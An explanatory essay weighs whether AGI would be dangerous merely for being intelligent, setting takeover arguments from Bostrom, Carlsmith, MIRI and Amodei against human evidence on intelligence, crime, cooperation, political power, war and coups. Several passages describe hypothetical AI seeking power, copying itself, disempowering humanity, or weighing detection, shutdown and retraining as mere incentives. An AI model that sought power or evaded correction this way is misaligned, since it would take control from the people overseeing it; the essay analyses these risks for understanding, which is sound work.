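# Would artificial general intelligence be dangerous merely because it is intelligent? The comparison with human individuals and populations

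## What is the argument from human intelligence, and what is the reply?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The worry that people might lose control of such a system is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Experts disagree about how seriously to take it. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the abilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

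A well-known argument that artificial general intelligence would be dangerous is that people dominate the planet because they are intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. A common objection is that intelligent people are seldom dangerous and great harm usually takes many people, so a machine's intelligence alone is no reason to fear it. Those who worry about AI reply that a machine would differ from a person in ways that make the human record a poor guide to how dangerous it would be.

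### The terms

Intelligence, in the sense this debate needs, is the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. It does not include success in achieving that goal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had power, the ability to bring about outcomes in the world even when others resist. If intelligence included power, "a more intelligent machine would be more powerful" would be true by definition, and no fact about people or machines could count against it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines "more intelligent" as better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering,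 and explicitly excludes being better at achieving objectives.

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. An AGI need not be that capable. On the usual understanding, a machine at the level of an ordinary person could qualify, though IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts have no agreed test for AGI. The difference matters because the worry is mostly about superintelligence, while much of the objection concerns machines at about the human level.

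A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's will, which could happen without anyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a permanent disempowerment in which people survive, perhaps in material comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction.

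### The gorilla argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard wording in *Superintelligence* (2014). Humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since other animals beat them on muscle and claw, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Others tell it with chimpanzees. In steps:

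1. Humans control the fate of gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. So an AI system more intelligent than humans would control the fate of humans.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and even sympathetic writers qualify that claim. Bostrom credits accumulated culture, technology and growing populations along with better brains. Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", and the main reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

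The argument also falls short of showing that people would come to harm, because it concludes only that the machine would be in control. A gorilla is in far more danger when its fate depends on a poacher than when it depends on a conscientious park ranger, even if the two humans are equally intelligent. To conclude that the machine would harm people, one has to add a premise about what it wants.

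### The objection

Critics answer from the record of human beings. No single author states the whole objection, but its parts fit together like this:

1. People are the only general intelligences with a long record, so that record is the best evidence of what general intelligence does in the world.
2. In that record, intelligence by itself is not dangerous, for at least one of these reasons:
   - (a) intelligent people seldom want to dominate others;
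   - (b) an intelligent individual can do little alone, since power lies in groups;
   - (c) billions of general intelligences already exist, and the world survives them.
3. An AGI would resemble people in whatever respects make this true.
4. So the intelligence of an AGI is, by itself, no reason to fear it.

Claims (a), (b) and (c) are independent. For example, someone could think that clever people are as power-hungry as anyone else and still hold that they achieve nothing alone.

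The best-known statement of the claim about motives is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argue that intelligence helps achieve goals but never supplies them. In their view it is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and does not create a drive to dominate. They say people link the two because humans descend from primates among whom intelligence helped to win rank. They suggest that if humans had descended from elephants, they might link intelligence with cooperation instead, because female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Zador and LeCun think that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They add, without offering data, that the people who seek positions of power "are rarely the smartest among us".

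Their essay contains two arguments that are in tension. The remark about power-seekers treats people as a guide to machines, but the larger argument depends on machines being unlike people. On this view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and so will have only the goals that people set for them. Relying on this argument means giving up premise 3, at least as it applies to motives. The argument also assumes that developers will succeed in setting the goals they intend, and it must be defended against the claim that a system with no drive to dominate could still seek power as a means to some other end.

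*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) is the fullest source for the claim about groups ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Grace compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, accumulated over generations, which reaches him through banks, trade and the internet. So we should not expect a machine "merely as smart as a human" to do much better than Alice unless it has something like Bob's connections.

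The same reasoning applies to the most intelligent people. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, worked on it. Grace infers that a machine somewhat smarter than a person would contribute a lot to some research project but would not do the work of a whole society.

Grace ends the essay by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome. The point about groups can also support the case for danger. If power comes from drawing on shared knowledge and working with others, AI systems that are good at those things could be powerful, and Grace guesses that they would be better at both than people are. But a person's power also depends on whether they have a job, a bank account and a vote, and AI systems could still be held back if people declined to give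 them these.

The claim about numbers comes from a blunter piece, *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, posted in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic. It argues that AGI already exists in the form of 7,714,576,923 humans, most of whom anyone can hire for less than two dollars an hour. Few people would say that the world most needs a higher birth rate, so the author sees little reason to expect artificial brains to make a great difference. In the author's view, progress is limited by tools, materials and time. Had Max Planck been born into a tribe of neolithic hunter-gatherers, he might have become a clever hunter or shaman, but he could not have made the same discoveries about physics.

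The post concludes that AGI would be useless. It is a short step from there to "harmless", but the post does not make that inference, so critics who cite the billions of existing minds as a reason for calm have to make it themselves. The premise about usefulness also looks weaker than it did in 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, so systems that fall short of AGI are already widely used at work.

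### The reply

People who worry about AI can accept nearly all of this as a description of human beings. What they reject is premise 3, the claim that an AGI would resemble people in the respects that matter. They name three differences:

- Once developers have trained a model, they can run many copies of it at once (a copy is one running instance), so a single AGI could amount to a population.
- Each copy could think and act many times faster than a person.
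- An AI's goals come out of its training, and they may be unlike the goals of any human being.

A commenter on the 2019 post made the first two points in passing, writing that artificial minds could be faster or cheaper than human minds, or better at working in teams. Any of these advantages, the commenter wrote, could make them enormously powerful even if no single one was smarter than the commenter.

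Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines all three differences in a thought experiment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and taking ten mental actions for every one of ours. He first asks what this country's intentions and goals would be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists the passage under "AI with nation-state power", and the label fits. Because Amodei asks people to fear a whole country of geniuses, he already grants Grace's point that one genius would not be enough to justify that fear.

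If the three differences are real and large, the objection's conclusion can be false even if all its claims about people are true. If the differences are small, or if a million copies can do only what people permit, the human record is about the best guide available.

### Sufficient causes and contributing causes

The objection is to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system is dangerous, whatever else is true of it. A more modest claim is that intelligence adds to danger when combined with harmful goals and access, meaning the tools, accounts, property, rights and positions through which a person or an AI can act on the world. People often treat these as one claim, but they need different evidence.

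Thousands of chemists go to work every day and poison nobody, so knowing chemistry is not enough to make someone dangerous. But a person who wants to poison a rival and has a key to the chemical storeroom is more dangerous if they know chemistry, and the harmless chemists are not evidence against this. To refute this modest claim, one would have to compare only would-be poisoners with keys and find that those who know chemistry do no more harm than those who don't.

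The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats capability as one of three conditions for loss of control. The system must also have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An AI system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, however capable the chatbot is. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject inferring greater danger from greater capability alone. They consider a combination of properties instead, but warn against treating it as a checklist. A person with harmful aims can do severe damage with a system that has little autonomy and no harmful goals of its own.

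### Do leading advocates think that intelligence is enough?

Mostly they do not, although some come close, and what they come close to varies.

Bostrom holds something like the strong claim about power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critic's paper, breaks Bostrom's case into propositions. One is that a system with enough of a lead in intelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and determine the fate of the world. Another is that a machine intelligence is unlikely to have goals in line with human values. Both must be true for the danger to follow. Likewise, according to the publisher's summary of Bostrom's book, humanity's survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, says in a passage that MIRI quotes that the danger lies in giving a superintelligent machine an objective that is not what one really wants.

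Carlsmith's case has six premises, including that people will have strong incentives to build capable systems that plan and understand how power works, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity. Most of these premises would be unnecessary if intelligence alone were sufficient. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

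Even MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is among the most pessimistic groups in the field, argues for goal-oriented behaviour as a separate step. Its research leaders would put the chance of human extinction at 90% or more without an aggressive response from governments. Yet an earlier paper, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, grants that artificial agents "would not automatically acquire a lust for power", and adds that they would not automatically acquire fairness or compassion either. MIRI also wants nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity, a condition that would make no sense if superintelligence were dangerous by definition.

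MIRI comes near the strong claim because of how it connects intelligence to danger. It holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, and, in *The problem* (2025), that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. If both claims are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine will tend to have the other traits that would make it dangerous. MIRI agrees that intelligence and goals are different things, so pointing this out does not answer its argument. Zador and LeCun would have to show that a machine can solve long problems without acquiring goals of its own, or that developers can reliably choose the goals it acquires.

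Mowshowitz makes the strongest claim, writing that Amodei's country of geniuses could obviously take over if it wanted to, and that "it probably effectively takes over even if it doesn't try", because merely by taking part in the economy it would come to control a growing share of resources. This argument doesn't require hostile goals, but it does require that the AI have access to resources. A machine that isn't allowed to own anything, or that hands its earnings to its owners, would gain no such share, and Grace thinks people would probably treat AI that way.

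## Are intelligent people less dangerous than other people?

Critics of AI risk often say that intelligent people are rarely dangerous, and for ordinary crime they are right. People who score higher on intelligence tests are less likely to have a criminal record, especially for violence. It is much less clear that they do less harm in total, because a handful of people do far more harm than most criminals, and each of them appears in crime statistics as one offender at most.

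### Intelligence and crime

Sweden used to test the intelligence of almost every young man for compulsory military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with the national register of convictions. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average. In a large subsample of brothers, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8. Among full brothers, the gap was 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points. Conviction rates fell as scores rose, across the whole scale.

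Something other than low intelligence, such as a troubled home, might both lower a boy's test scores and make him more likely to become violent. To check this, Frisell and colleagues compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. The association between full brothers was roughly half as strong as in the ordinary comparison (a regression coefficient of −0.10 instead of −0.19). Some of that drop occurs because the test is imprecise, which weakens the association more when the people compared are similar. Because of this, the researchers would have expected a coefficient between about −0.14 and −0.17 even if family background played no part. They conclude that childhood environment explains some of the link but not most of it.

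*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) found much the same among more than 20,000 Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records covering ages 15 to 21. *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* (Stewart-Williams) describes these results as showing that crime fell almost in a straight line as IQ rose, but that the decline seemed to level off or even slightly reverse at the highest scores. *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?* (Mears and Cochran, 2013) found a curve in American survey data, with less offending at both the low and the high end. The top of the range matters most for a comparison with very capable machines, but it has the fewest people to study.

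The link between lower intelligence and aggression is an average over large groups, and it predicts little about any one person. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 131 studies by the psychobiologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues. Across 33,118 people, the correlation between intelligence and aggressive behaviour ranged from −0.09 to −0.20. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is at most 4%. Illness may explain some of the link. Hutten and colleagues pooled 101 studies and found that offenders scored 0.44 standard deviations below non-offenders on cognitive tests, but the gap largely disappeared when the non-offenders had clinical conditions.

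More intelligent people seem to commit fewer crimes, although differences in who gets caught may exaggerate the link. According to Urruela (2025), prison inmates average half a standard deviation below the general population in IQ, but inmates are only the offenders who were caught. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that this explains part of their own result, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may fare worse under interrogation. Stewart-Williams accepts that more intelligent criminals are probably better at evading arrest, but thinks that more intelligent people mostly just commit fewer crimes. That seems right, because earlier researchers found a similar link when they asked people to report their own offences, a measure that doesn't depend on the police catching them.

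A bigger problem for the critics is that the worry about AI is almost entirely about planned harm. Romero-Martínez and colleagues found that low intelligence is associated mainly with reactive violence, meaning impulsive outbursts in response to frustration or threat, and not with violence that people plan in order to get something. A man might throw a punch, for example, because he can't find the words to end an argument. Violence of that kind tells us very little about whether a machine would seek power because power is useful.

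The more modest claim is that intelligence adds to the danger from someone who already has harmful goals and access. Testing this requires a different comparison. The nearest evidence comes from studies that follow young people at high risk of offending, in which the more intelligent ones offend less. This counts somewhat against the claim, but young people at risk of offending don't necessarily have a harmful goal, and most of those studied presumably had no plan that intelligence could have helped them carry out.

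### Are intelligent people nicer?

LeCun told TIME in 2024 that the desire to dominate is "not correlated with intelligence at all". Research on personality mostly supports his claim. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pools 143 studies on intelligence and three unpleasant traits: psychopathy, narcissism (which includes wanting to dominate others) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people without scruple). The correlation with intelligence was −0.08 for psychopathy and 0.02 for each of the other two. The negative link with psychopathy came from its impulsive and criminal side. Superficial charm and manipulation had no relation to intelligence.

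Intelligence does not seem to make people more or less domineering. Its correlation with manipulativeness is near zero, which means that manipulative people are about as common among the very intelligent as among everyone else.

Experiments on cooperation help explain how people can behave better without having better motives. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) ran games with 792 participants, mostly university students. In the main experiment, they sorted people into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test, without telling them so, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 points each per round, and two who both defected earned 25 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. After every round there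 was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained a player 2 points immediately but put 23 points at risk in every later round.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. By the end, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40%. Much of the difference came from small lapses by players in the low-scoring groups, who were more likely to defect just after both sides had cooperated. The resulting breakdowns in cooperation added up.

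The high-scoring players were not kinder, though. When asked why they cooperated, the two groups were equally likely to say that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. The high-scoring players also punished defectors at least as often as the low-scoring players did. When the chance of another round fell from 75% to 50%, their advantage mostly disappeared, and cooperation was low in both groups in all but one session. Intelligence helped people stick to a profitable strategy, which in this game happened to be cooperation.

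The effect of intelligence on cooperation can even reverse. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how their own ability compared with their partner's. More intelligent players then cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma if their partner was less able. In a second game, the players had to settle on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. The more intelligent players tried to force their own preference on their partner, though they gave way more often when the gap between the two payoffs was large. A superintelligence dealing with people would always know that it was the abler partner, which is the condition in which intelligent people in these experiments became harder to work with.

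### Do the most intelligent people hold power?

Zador and LeCun also think that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Swedish data can be used to test this, because the army that tested the conscripts also tested most of the country's future male politicians. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above the average man. Members of parliament scored 0.84 (about 13 points) above, which puts their average ahead of roughly 80% of men. Scores rose with rank, from losing candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family privilege was not the main reason for their higher scores.

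Zador and LeCun are right in a narrow sense, because medical doctors scored higher than any group of politicians, and lawyers and academic social scientists outscored mayors. The top 4% of men all get the same score on the test, so it can't show how many politicians are truly exceptional. But power in Sweden does not go to people of average or below-average intelligence. This may not hold elsewhere, because Sweden is a stable democracy whose voters say they want competent politicians, and people who take power by force may be different.

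The politicians also stood out more for earning power than for intelligence. Members of parliament were 1.4 standard deviations above average on a measure of earning power, a larger gap than on the intelligence test. Grace similarly notes that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. She describes elected representatives as slightly smarter than average and says that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She adds that many of the people who become rich and famous through their minds are writers, actors and comedians, who display their intelligence more than they use it to make decisions.

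The Mensa example is weak, because Mensa is a social club and doesn't try to run anything. The earnings figures are better evidence. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between the intelligence score and their measure of earning power, although that measure leaves out differences due to schooling, one of the main ways intelligent people come to earn more. This suggests that intelligence gives a person a modest advantage within a society. It doesn't show how often clever people lack power because they can't get it, rather than because they aren't interested in it.

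### Frequency and severity

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people of average intelligence commit a violent crime, with one victim each. Among highly intelligent people, only 2 in 1,000 do, but one of them has 49 victims and the other has one. The intelligent group then has a fifth as many offenders but five times as many victims. A study of conviction rates would correctly find that its members are less likely to be violent, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that they do less harm.

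The Swedish study counted men with at least one violent conviction, so it can't distinguish these cases by the number of victims. It does offer some weak evidence for the critics. Men convicted of homicide averaged 3.6 on the nine-point scale, slightly below the 3.8 average for violent offenders in general, so within ordinary crime the gravest offenders were no more intelligent than the rest. But even the worst ordinary murderer does far less harm than an official who organises mass killing.

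The best-known data on such officials come from Nuremberg, where the American prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 leading Nazis on trial after the Second World War. All of them scored above 100, and the average was about 128. Hermann Göring scored 138. High intelligence did not stop these men from taking part in some of the greatest crimes in history.

It is harder to show that intelligence made the Nuremberg defendants worse. Gilbert tested men who had reached the top of a government, and the Swedish results suggest that such people tend to be intelligent whatever the government does. One would need to compare them with less intelligent men who had held the same offices with the same aims. Within the group, IQ was a poor guide to guilt. The tribunal acquitted the highest scorer, the banker Hjalmar Schacht, and sentenced the lowest, the propagandist Julius Streicher,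 to death. None of the defendants acted alone, and how much of the harm came from the organisation around them is a separate question.

Violent extremists are another common counterexample. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists with a university education. This is evidence against the view that technical training makes people peaceful. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the engineers were compared with other graduates, including physicists and doctors, who are also intelligent. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that frustrated career hopes and personality traits such as a craving for order explain the pattern. An engineering degree may make a violent person more capable, but their finding is about who joins extremist groups and doesn't show that engineers kill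 more people after joining.

### Restriction of range

Most of the correlations above are small, but intelligence could still matter a lot for power or danger, because the size of a correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If everyone is about equally intelligent, other things will determine who is more powerful or dangerous, even if intelligence has a strong effect. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

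Suppose that a person's power is their ability plus their luck, and that luck is equally likely to add or subtract 10 points. Take two groups, each with equal numbers of people at three levels of ability.

| Ability levels in the group | Power of the ablest with bad luck | Power of the least able with good luck | Correlation of ability and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 100, 102 | 92 | 108 | 0.16 |
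| 50, 100, 150 | 140 | 60 | 0.97 |

In both groups, each point of ability adds a point of power. Luck outweighs ability in the first group, so someone who studied only that group might conclude that ability hardly matters. In the second group, the most able members always win. If human beings are like the first group and a superintelligence would have an ability of 150, then we can learn little about what the machine could do from the failure of clever people to rule the world.

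*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports correlations between psychopathy and intelligence in seven sets of raw data. Most were around −0.1 when the sets were analysed separately, but the correlation was −0.32 when they were combined. The separate correlations may have been weaker because each sample covered only a narrow range of people. The pooled figure could also come from other differences between the samples, and an earlier analysis that corrected for restriction of range found that its results barely changed.

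Grace doubts that people are so alike in intelligence. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, enough for the better player to win practically every game. She roughly estimates the gap between amateur and random play at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range could be as large as the whole range below it. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Chess skill takes years of practice, so it is an imperfect stand-in for general intelligence, but Grace is right that the claim of a narrow human range needs evidence. Without that evidence, appealing to restriction of range only explains how intelligence could matter more than it seems to.

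The critics could also use the argument themselves. If more intelligence means less crime, and the narrow human range hides how strong the effect is, then a superintelligence should be extraordinarily law-abiding. Hardly anyone believes this, and for good reason. The trend would have to continue far beyond the most intelligent person ever tested, but the Finnish data suggest it may already flatten out within the human range.

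### Would the pattern hold for an AI?

That depends on why intelligent people commit less crime. Stewart-Williams suggests that they have more self-control, weigh long-term consequences better, and have better opportunities, so that crime is a crude solution to problems they can solve in other ways. An AI might well have the first two. But foresight keeps people from committing crimes because the consequences are usually bad for the criminal. A bank clerk who thinks carefully about stealing from the safe will think about prison, disgrace and the loss of a salary. If none of these could happen, thinking carefully would give the clerk a reason to take the money.

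Statistics on intelligence are also drawn from people, who are alike in other ways. Nearly everyone wants company, comfort and the good opinion of others, and most people care about their families. Everyone needs sleep and will die, and the police can lock anyone up. Grace observes that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because doing so isn't in their interests. She expects incentives to restrain an advanced AI across a smaller range of goals than they would a person, because the AI would be more capable.

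For the human correlation to carry over, something like the following would have to be true of an AI:

- Honest work and trade would have to serve its goals better than harming people would.
- People would have to be able to detect its misdeeds and respond with something that it wanted to avoid, such as shutdown or retraining.
- It would have to expect to go on needing people, as the players did who had a 75% chance of meeting again.
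- These things would have to remain true as it became more capable than anyone in the studies.

An AI of about human ability, closely supervised and able to act only through its employer's accounts, could meet the first three conditions even if its goals were rather strange. A superintelligence might meet them too, but only if its goals or circumstances led it to. Studies of Swedish conscripts can't show whether they would.

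If 1% of intelligent people are dangerous, a group of a million intelligent people includes about 10,000 dangerous ones, and the other 990,000 can help stop them. Copies of one AI model, however, come from the same training and may share the same goals, so a 1% chance that the model is dangerous could mean a 1% chance that all of its million copies are.

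## Does large-scale human harm depend on numbers and organisation?

The worst harms people have done to one another have nearly always required many people. The Nuremberg defendants, for example, relied on soldiers, railway workers, guards and clerks. Critics of AI risk arguments use this to claim that an intelligent individual can do little alone, because power lies in groups. History mostly supports this, but small groups have occasionally done enormous damage, which suggests that numbers matter mainly for the work and obedience that people supply.

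### War deaths and population

In 2017, two teams published measurements of how war deaths change with the size of a society. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state, and countries that fought in the world wars (19 in the first and 22 in the second). Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* reports their finding that larger human societies lose more people in war but a smaller share of their population. Godfrey (2019), in *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature*, quotes their finding that the number of deaths among chimpanzees did not depend on community size.

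Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, fitted power laws, in which one quantity grows as another raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is 1, the two grow in proportion. If it is below 1, the first lags behind the second, and if it is above 1, the first pulls ahead. A "war group" is everyone a society commits to fighting, such as an army or a band of warriors. Across 295 cases, the best fit was

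war group = 0.10 × population^0.86

By this formula, a society of 1,000 people would field about 38 fighters, or 3.8% of its members, and a country of 10 million would field about 105,000, or about 1%. The team fitted two more relationships in the same way.

| Relationship | Data | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase in the first quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and size of war group | 295 cases | 0.86 | 7.2 times as many fighters |
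| Size of war group and deaths in the conflict | 430 conflicts | 1.18 | 15 times as many deaths |
| Population and total deaths in a world war | 65 national death tolls | 0.82 | 6.6 times as many deaths |

On the last line, a country with ten times as many people has 6.6 times as many deaths, so each person's risk of dying is about a third lower.

The evidence for this lower risk is weaker than it first appears. The 95% confidence interval for the last exponent is 0.61 to 1.03, so deaths may rise in proportion to population. The comparison of war groups was also uneven, because the data on small societies came from times of war, while many of the states were at peace. When Oka and colleagues compared small societies only with states that were at war or had conscription, and allowed for size, they found no significant difference in how heavily each invested in fighting. Population also did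 not predict deaths in 47 smaller American and British wars, presumably because losses in a minor campaign depend on how many soldiers a country sends.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that states made people safer. He estimated that war killed an average of 524 per 100,000 people a year in 27 recent stateless societies, and at most about half that in states, even counting the two world wars. Falk replied that small societies are more vulnerable but not more violent, just as a person is at greater risk in a dark alley than at a football game. In *Steven Pinker*, a Scientific American article about the dispute, Pinker objects that population explains little about who died in the Second World War. He says the Soviet Union suffered far more than India because Hitler invaded it, while India was thousands of miles from the main fighting.

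Pinker mostly discusses deaths per head, while Falk and Hildebolt discuss what the totals imply. If a band of 100 people loses four of them in a year and a country of 100 million loses a million, the country's citizens are four times safer, but 250,000 times as many people have died there. Deaths per head matter to someone choosing where to live, but the total matters more when asking how much harm an agent could do. A few enormous wars account for most of that total. Falk and Hildebolt, again in Godfrey's extracts, cite a calculation from 97 wars between states that a tenfold increase in deaths makes a war only 2.6 times less likely. Wars at each tenfold step up in size would therefore cause nearly four times as many deaths in total as wars at the step below.

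None of this directly tests the critics' claim, because a larger population has more potential victims as well as more potential killers. A direct test would compare deaths with the number of people doing the killing. Oka and colleagues' second relationship comes closest to this, and it supports the critics, since the size of the fighting forces accounts for 82% of the variation in deaths on a logarithmic scale.

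But the deaths can far outnumber the fighters. The Biafran war of 1967 to 1970 involved about 150,000 combatants and killed around a million people, of whom at most 75,000 were combatants. Most of the others died from hunger and the collapse of public health services. Oka and colleagues think such collapses explain better than improved weapons do why deaths grow faster than armies. People in a large society depend on farms, roads, hospitals and markets to stay alive, and wrecking these takes much less labour than running them. Organisation makes a society more powerful, but this dependence also lets an enemy kill people without having to reach each of them.

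Organisation doesn't seem to make people crueller. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) coded historical and ethnographic records of 73 societies and found little or no evidence that larger or more centralised societies were more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately. An earlier study of 42 societies by the anthropologist Keith Otterbein found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children, so the question remains open. If Basava is right, large states do more harm mostly because they can reach more people.

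### Why mass harm takes many hands

Suppose a ruler wants to arrest 100,000 opponents, and each arrest takes four police officers a full day. The arrests would take 400,000 days of work. One person would need more than a thousand years, and a force of 1,000 officers would need over a year, by which time many opponents would have fled. The ruler therefore needs a great deal of labour at once.

Soldiers need supplies. Oka and colleagues argue that the cost of training, arming, feeding and housing soldiers limits the size of a state's army. A band of 300 people might send 100 to fight for a few days before they return to farming, but a country of ten million might be able to maintain only 50,000 soldiers. Supplying an army also takes taxpayers, drivers, cooks and accountants, most of whom never see a victim.

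All these people also have to do as they are told. They can refuse openly, work slowly, lose the paperwork or warn the victims. A ruler can replace one official who refuses much more easily than most of them at once, so refusal is most effective when many people refuse together. What each person expects the others to do therefore matters a great deal.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what most others do. He studied 471 attempted coups between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. Suppose the side that most of 100 officers join will take power and imprison the other officers. If every officer expects 80 of the others to join the plotters, all of them will join, even if they privately dislike the plot. If the same officers, with the same opinions, expect only 20 to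 join, all of them will stay loyal.

Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They backed the side they thought would win, partly out of responsibility for their soldiers. Plotters therefore hurry to seize radio and television stations to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

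In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. The top military officers supported them, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread word that many soldiers were deserting. When the plotters had to decide whether to storm the Russian parliament, they were almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off the attack. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

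South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was lawfully in command when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. *Special Note*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict on him, shows that he still relied on many other people. Yoon told the army's special warfare commander to have lawmakers dragged out of the National Assembly. He called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a blockade of the building. The defence minister asked the head of military counterintelligence to find 14 people, including party leaders, for possible arrest by the military. The head of counterintelligence then asked the deputy director of the intelligence service to locate them.

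Soldiers broke windows and entered the building, but they did not remove the lawmakers, some of whom had climbed over a wall to get in. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted only hours. The court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. It removed Yoon from office in April 2025. He later received a life sentence for rebellion, which he has appealed (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

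The need for cooperation can also hinder decent people, however. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government. Most of their colleagues refused to cooperate, and some who had gone along at first deserted them once the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Orbach argues that loyalty to Hitler was so strong in the army that nobody could have believed a coup would succeed while he lived.

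Orbach takes this as evidence that Singh underrates ideology. A 1936 rebellion in Tokyo supports his view, because backing for the rebels collapsed when the emperor, whom Japanese soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a similar doubt, citing a Ghanaian coup in 1967 that failed after loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters, even though the plotters had controlled the flow of information. People's own convictions can therefore matter as well as their guesses about what others will do, and a leader with devoted followers is less likely to face refusal.

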